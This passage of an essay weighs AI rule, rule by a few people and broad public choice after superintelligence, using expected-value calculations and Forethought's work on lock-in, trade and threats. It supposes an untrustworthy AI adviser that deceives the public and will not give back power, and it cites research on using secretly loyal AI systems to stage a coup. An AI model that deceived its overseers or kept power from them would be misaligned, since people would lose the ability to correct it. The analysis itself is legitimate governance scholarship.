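| The public can't recognise bad advice | 100 / 0 | 90 / 10 | 50% |
| An untrustworthy AI governs badly but causes no disaster | 100 / 50 | 90 / 60 | 50% |
| An untrustworthy AI does something far worse than extinction | 100 / −500 | 90 / 60 | 98% |

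The figure of 60 is the hardest to defend. It assumes that people can often resist a deceptive adviser, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were poor at noticing false claims. If a deceptive AI could talk the public into almost anything, the fourth row would be more realistic. Much less confidence would then be enough to justify AI rule, but only because the alternative would be so much worse. At 50% confidence, both arrangements would be worth 50, and the sensible response would be to keep looking for a better adviser.

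The calculation also treats the decision as final. A public that keeps control can hand it over later, but an untrustworthy AI is unlikely to hand it back. Suppose people are 90% confident in the AI. Handing over power immediately is worth 90, and keeping it for good is worth 87. Alternatively, they could wait while auditors examine the AI. If the auditors would expose half of all untrustworthy AIs and never fail a trustworthy one, and waiting would cost one point if the AI is trustworthy, then waiting is worth

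0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0) = 92.1

So being above the break-even point is not enough to justify AI rule today. In this example, waiting is still best unless it loses more than about 3.3 points. The loss could be that large if people were dying of diseases that the AI would cure faster without human interference.

### The case for a few rulers

Small-group rule looks dangerous because powerful rulers have often treated people terribly. Its defenders reply that these rulers usually had reasons that superintelligence would remove. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo to get rubber, and Russian nobles often demanded the most from their serfs when facing financial ruin. Many other rulers caused famines because officials lied to them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not need anyone's labour or have to fear rebellion, and could learn the truth by asking.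 He could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing.

According to this argument, competing for power corrupts people, while secure power would let them become better. Most people wish others more good than harm. A secure ruler who might live for centuries would have time to hear criticism, ask his adviser whether it was right, and revise his opinions.

The case also rests on the danger of rivalry. If many people controlled AIs that could invent weapons or build still more powerful AIs, everyone would be safe only if there were a good defence against every weapon that anyone invented. A single weapon without one could be fatal. Preventing anyone from developing such a weapon might require surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold supreme power anyway.

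One advocate of this view puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler at 90 to 99%, and the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10%. These are personal guesses, not based on data, and the same advocate considers the question far too uncertain to bet the future on. The expected value also varies widely within these ranges. If a decent ruler is worth 85 and a horrible one −500, because he might torture people for as long as he lived, the expected value is about 79 when the chance of a horrible ruler is 1%, but only about 27 when it is 10%.

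A small group could be much safer than one person. If each of five rulers independently had a 5% chance of being horrible, there would be only about a 0.1% chance that at least three of them were horrible. In practice, though, ruthless people may choose ruthless colleagues, or one member may remove the others.

An opponent of the argument points out that Leopold treated Belgians well while his regime was brutalising the Congolese. His temperament was the same in both countries, but he had far more power over the Congolese. Not needing people doesn't stop a ruler from harming them, either. The early United States had little use for Native Americans' labour but still took their land. A ruler who needed nobody could also create new beings that he liked better than us, or impose his religion on everybody. He might never accept an adviser that told him he was wrong.

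The defenders are probably right that a ruler would have fewer material reasons to be cruel, but it is much less clear whether he would improve. People often reconsider their lives because something has gone wrong, and a perfectly comfortable ruler might never feel the need. He might also ask his AI early on to alter his mind in a way that made later doubts less likely.

Another problem is who ends up ruling. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) warns that people who seize global power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. This bias could be weaker if gaining power depended on technical foresight rather than skill at political intrigue, but nobody has yet gained global power that way.

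The argument from rivalry opposes giving everyone an unrestricted superintelligence, but broad choice doesn't require that. The public could vote to keep the most dangerous systems under guard and let everyone consult versions that refuse to design weapons. The advocate of concentrated power accepts that a small group in control of an AI would do much better if it took directions from the public. Both sides would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence that simply obeys its owners.

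### One ruler's values or a share for everyone

Even a kind ruler might aim at the wrong future. *Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, asks whether people with good information and plenty of time would come to agree about which futures are best and want to bring them about. If so, it would matter much less who ruled. The essay reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts thought even a global dictator would probably reach the right future in the end.

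MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt it. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support curing malaria. But if each could design a galaxy from scratch, the first might fill it with beings in uniform bliss who wanted almost nothing, and the second would consider that a waste.

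Superintelligent advisers might not close this gap. Politicians today pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to pursue it, and people could treat AI the same way. Someone who learned that long reflection would change his values might decide not to reflect. Great wealth might not make people much more generous either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes without spending any capital, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of those potential earnings.

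They think it more likely that a minority would aim at the best future and try to reach it by trading with everyone else. To see how this affects the choice of arrangement, suppose that a tenth of people would use whatever they controlled to produce the best possible future, and that whatever everyone else did would be worth almost nothing by comparison. If one randomly chosen person rules the universe, there is a 10% chance of getting nearly all the possible value. If everyone gets an equal share of the universe's resources, a tenth of those resources will certainly go to the best use.

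The equal split and the random ruler have the same expected value if value rises in proportion to resources, for instance because each additional happy world adds as much as the last. The equal split is better if returns diminish. If value rises with the square root of resources, a tenth of the resources yields about 32% of the possible value. The random ruler is better if returns increase, as they might if the best future requires enormous projects that are worthless when half finished. If value rises with the square of resources, a tenth of them yields only 1%.

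Trade can break the tie. In Forethought's example, most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, for which the Milky Way is big enough, while a minority wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happiness. If the minority gives up its claims to the Milky Way in return for distant galaxies, both groups can get nearly everything they want.

For example, suppose that 1% of all stars are nearby and 99% are far away, and that each tenth of the population starts with a tenth of both. The group that aims at the best future trades its nearby stars to the others for half of their distant ones, and ends up with about 54% of all stars.

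| Arrangement | Expected share of the possible value, if value is proportional to resources | If value rises with the square root of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Random ruler | 10% | 10% |
| Equal split without trade | 10% | 32% |
| Equal split with trade | 54% | 74% |
| Majority vote on the use of all resources | About 0% | About 0% |

The last row is a problem for defenders of broad choice. If the other nine tenths of the population can agree on a plan, they can outvote the minority and use every star for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly warn that a majority could ban things it hardly cares about but a minority values highly. A vote would produce the benefits of an equal split only if the voters first agreed to divide the resources, or if a constitution protected each group's share.

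Trade also works less well when everybody wants as much as possible of the same thing. If the other groups want to cover the distant galaxies with monuments to themselves, and always want more, they will not give up half their stars for little in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people with similar values can have less to gain from trade than people with very different values. For example, two groups that each care only about worshipping their own god have little to offer each other, but either could make a good bargain with an environmentalist.

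A single ruler has nobody to trade with. A ruler who wanted only the Milky Way might give everything else away, which could do as much good as trade, but if he refused, the others would have nothing to offer him. Those competing to become the ruler may also prefer a secure share to a gamble. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that the United States should prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. If the value of a share grows with the square root of its size, the secure share is worth about 89% as much as the whole pie, and the gamble only 80%.

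### Threats and second thoughts

The independence that lets groups trade also lets them threaten one another. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless he gives her some of his stars. If he gives in, he has fewer stars to use well, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat to show that she meant it.

Even a few threats could cancel most of the gains from trade. Suppose that 1% of all stars end up being used to carry out threats, and that each does 20 times as much harm as a well-used star does good. In the proportional case, the value of the equal split with trade falls from 54% to 34%. If each does 100 times as much harm, the value falls to −46%, far worse than the random ruler's 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard threats as a serious gap in their analysis, because few people have published work about them,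 partly for fear of encouraging them. They are unsure whether rival groups could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

A sole ruler has no rivals who could threaten him in this way, which is an advantage of concentrated power. But the lack of rivals doesn't protect anyone from a ruler who enjoys cruelty.

A ruler might also come to aim at the best future after he has taken power. If a ruler who starts with other aims has a 20% chance of changing his mind, the chance of reaching the best future rises from 10% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. But if ordinary people are just as likely to change their minds, the share of the population that aims at the best future also grows from 10% to 28%. With proportional returns and no trade, the random ruler and the equal split are still tied. Reflection favours the ruler only if he is more likely than other people to change his mind. Even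 if nobody else changed theirs, he would need about a 49% chance of changing his to match the 54% that the equal split achieves through trade.

Forethought expects a dictator to reflect less than other people. Moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views against people who disagree, and a dictator never has to listen to them. The defenders of secure power expect him to reflect more, because he has time and an honest adviser, but neither side has observed anybody in that position.

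### When a decision becomes permanent

All of these estimates depend heavily on how long an arrangement lasts. Forethought explains how a government with advanced AI might make its rules permanent. The government could train an AI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then put the AI in charge of the police and the army. It could store copies of the AI in many places so that no accident would destroy them all. It could also reload the original version from time to time to check that later ones had not drifted from their goal.

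In the past, rulers died and their successors had other ideas. A ruler who could live indefinitely, or copy his mind into a computer, would have no successor. He could also design later generations to approve of him, so his regime would not need to spy on anyone. This is lock-in even though the ruler could change course at any time, because he never will and nobody else can.

A government doesn't need all this technology from the start. If it can make itself secure for 10 years, it can use that time to become secure for another 20, and then for 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before permanent control is technically possible.

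In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a sceptic doubts that any power could keep its values stable and impose them everywhere forever. He thinks this could only result from a sudden, runaway improvement in a single AI, which he finds implausible. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. The first objection is a good reason to think lock-in is less likely than MacAskill believes. The second is little comfort, since a billion years of bad government would be a catastrophe.

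Broad choice can also produce lock-in. A majority could design its descendants to agree with it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that settle them first may keep them indefinitely, even if no single group dominates. Forethought therefore suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later.

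An expiry date only works if somebody can enforce it. An AI or a dictator strong enough to rule the world could also ignore the date, so AI rule would be temporary only if people kept enough independent power to end it. A temporary arrangement among several powerful groups is more credible, because each has a reason to hold the others to it.

But keeping every option open is also risky. If the public has a 1% chance of making a disastrous, irreversible choice in each 20-year term, the chance that it makes at least one in 1,000 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. This is a reason to make a few things as permanent as possible, such as a ban on anyone taking sole control, while leaving the rest open.

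Broad choice may also collapse without anyone voting to end it. Rulers have usually needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight. Forethought warns that democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour. It cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to stage a coup, for instance by making military systems openly or secretly loyal to one leader.

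This weakens the case against AI rule in the original calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that broad choice decays into small-group rule, which is worth 50 with a trustworthy adviser and 30 with an untrustworthy one. Broad choice is then worth 82 and 54 instead of 90 and 60, and the confidence in the adviser's trustworthiness required to justify AI rule falls from 86% to 75%. People who favour broad choice therefore have good reason to work on preventing coups as well as on improving public judgment.

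### Whether competition derails moral progress

Competition between groups that share power could also make everyone's moral thinking worse. If rival groups all had superhuman persuaders, they might manipulate people instead of debating with them, in which case the ideas that spread most easily would win. Forethought includes something like this among the possible obstacles to a good future, along with the risk that evolutionary pressures decide humanity's future instead of humanity choosing it. A wise ruler could protect free discussion from these pressures and set up better ways of making moral progress.

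That would be valuable, but it assumes a ruler who wants his own opinions tested. Anyone that wise might do nearly as much good by persuading rival groups to limit their competition. Forethought is fairly hopeful about such limits, because very few leaders would want their economies to double every six months. The United States could promise to build only a certain number of power stations a year, and China could check whether it kept the promise before making its own. Limits on software would be harder to verify, since a country could improve its AI without building anything that others could see.

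Mutual limits wouldn't make anyone want to discover the best future, but they would reduce the pressure on groups to manipulate people. Competition is therefore a much better reason to negotiate limits than to have a single ruler. It would become a serious argument for a single ruler if rivals could not detect cheating and losing the race meant losing everything.

### Reasons that do not depend on results

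Donahue thinks the usual objections to epistocracy fail against AI rule, but he still rejects it. His "Collective Moral Achievement Objection" is that no form of epistocracy gives peoples, as opposed to individuals, enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. For example, if a country abolishes a serious injustice after decades of argument, its people have achieved something together that they could not have claimed if an AI had made the decision. Under AI rule, individuals could still be brave or generous, but they would have far fewer moral achievements as a people.

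This objection applies however accurate the AI is, unlike objections based on the AI's mistakes. But the victims of the injustice might have preferred that the AI end it decades earlier. Lechterman discusses a related idea, that people would feel alienated from a society whose laws did not come from their own decisions. He is unsure how much weight to give this, and thinks many people might accept some alienation in exchange for much less injustice.

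Another reason of this kind is Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't entitle anyone to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietician may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to control his meals.

A calculation of outcomes could still account for Donahue's objection if collective achievement is among the goods that make a future valuable. Suppose it is worth 5 points that the original figures left out. Broad choice would then be worth 95 with a trustworthy AI and 65 with an untrustworthy one, and we would need to be about 93% confident that the AI was trustworthy, instead of 86%, for AI rule to match broad choice. If collective achievement were worth 10 points or more, AI rule could never do better than broad choice, even if the AI were certain to be trustworthy.
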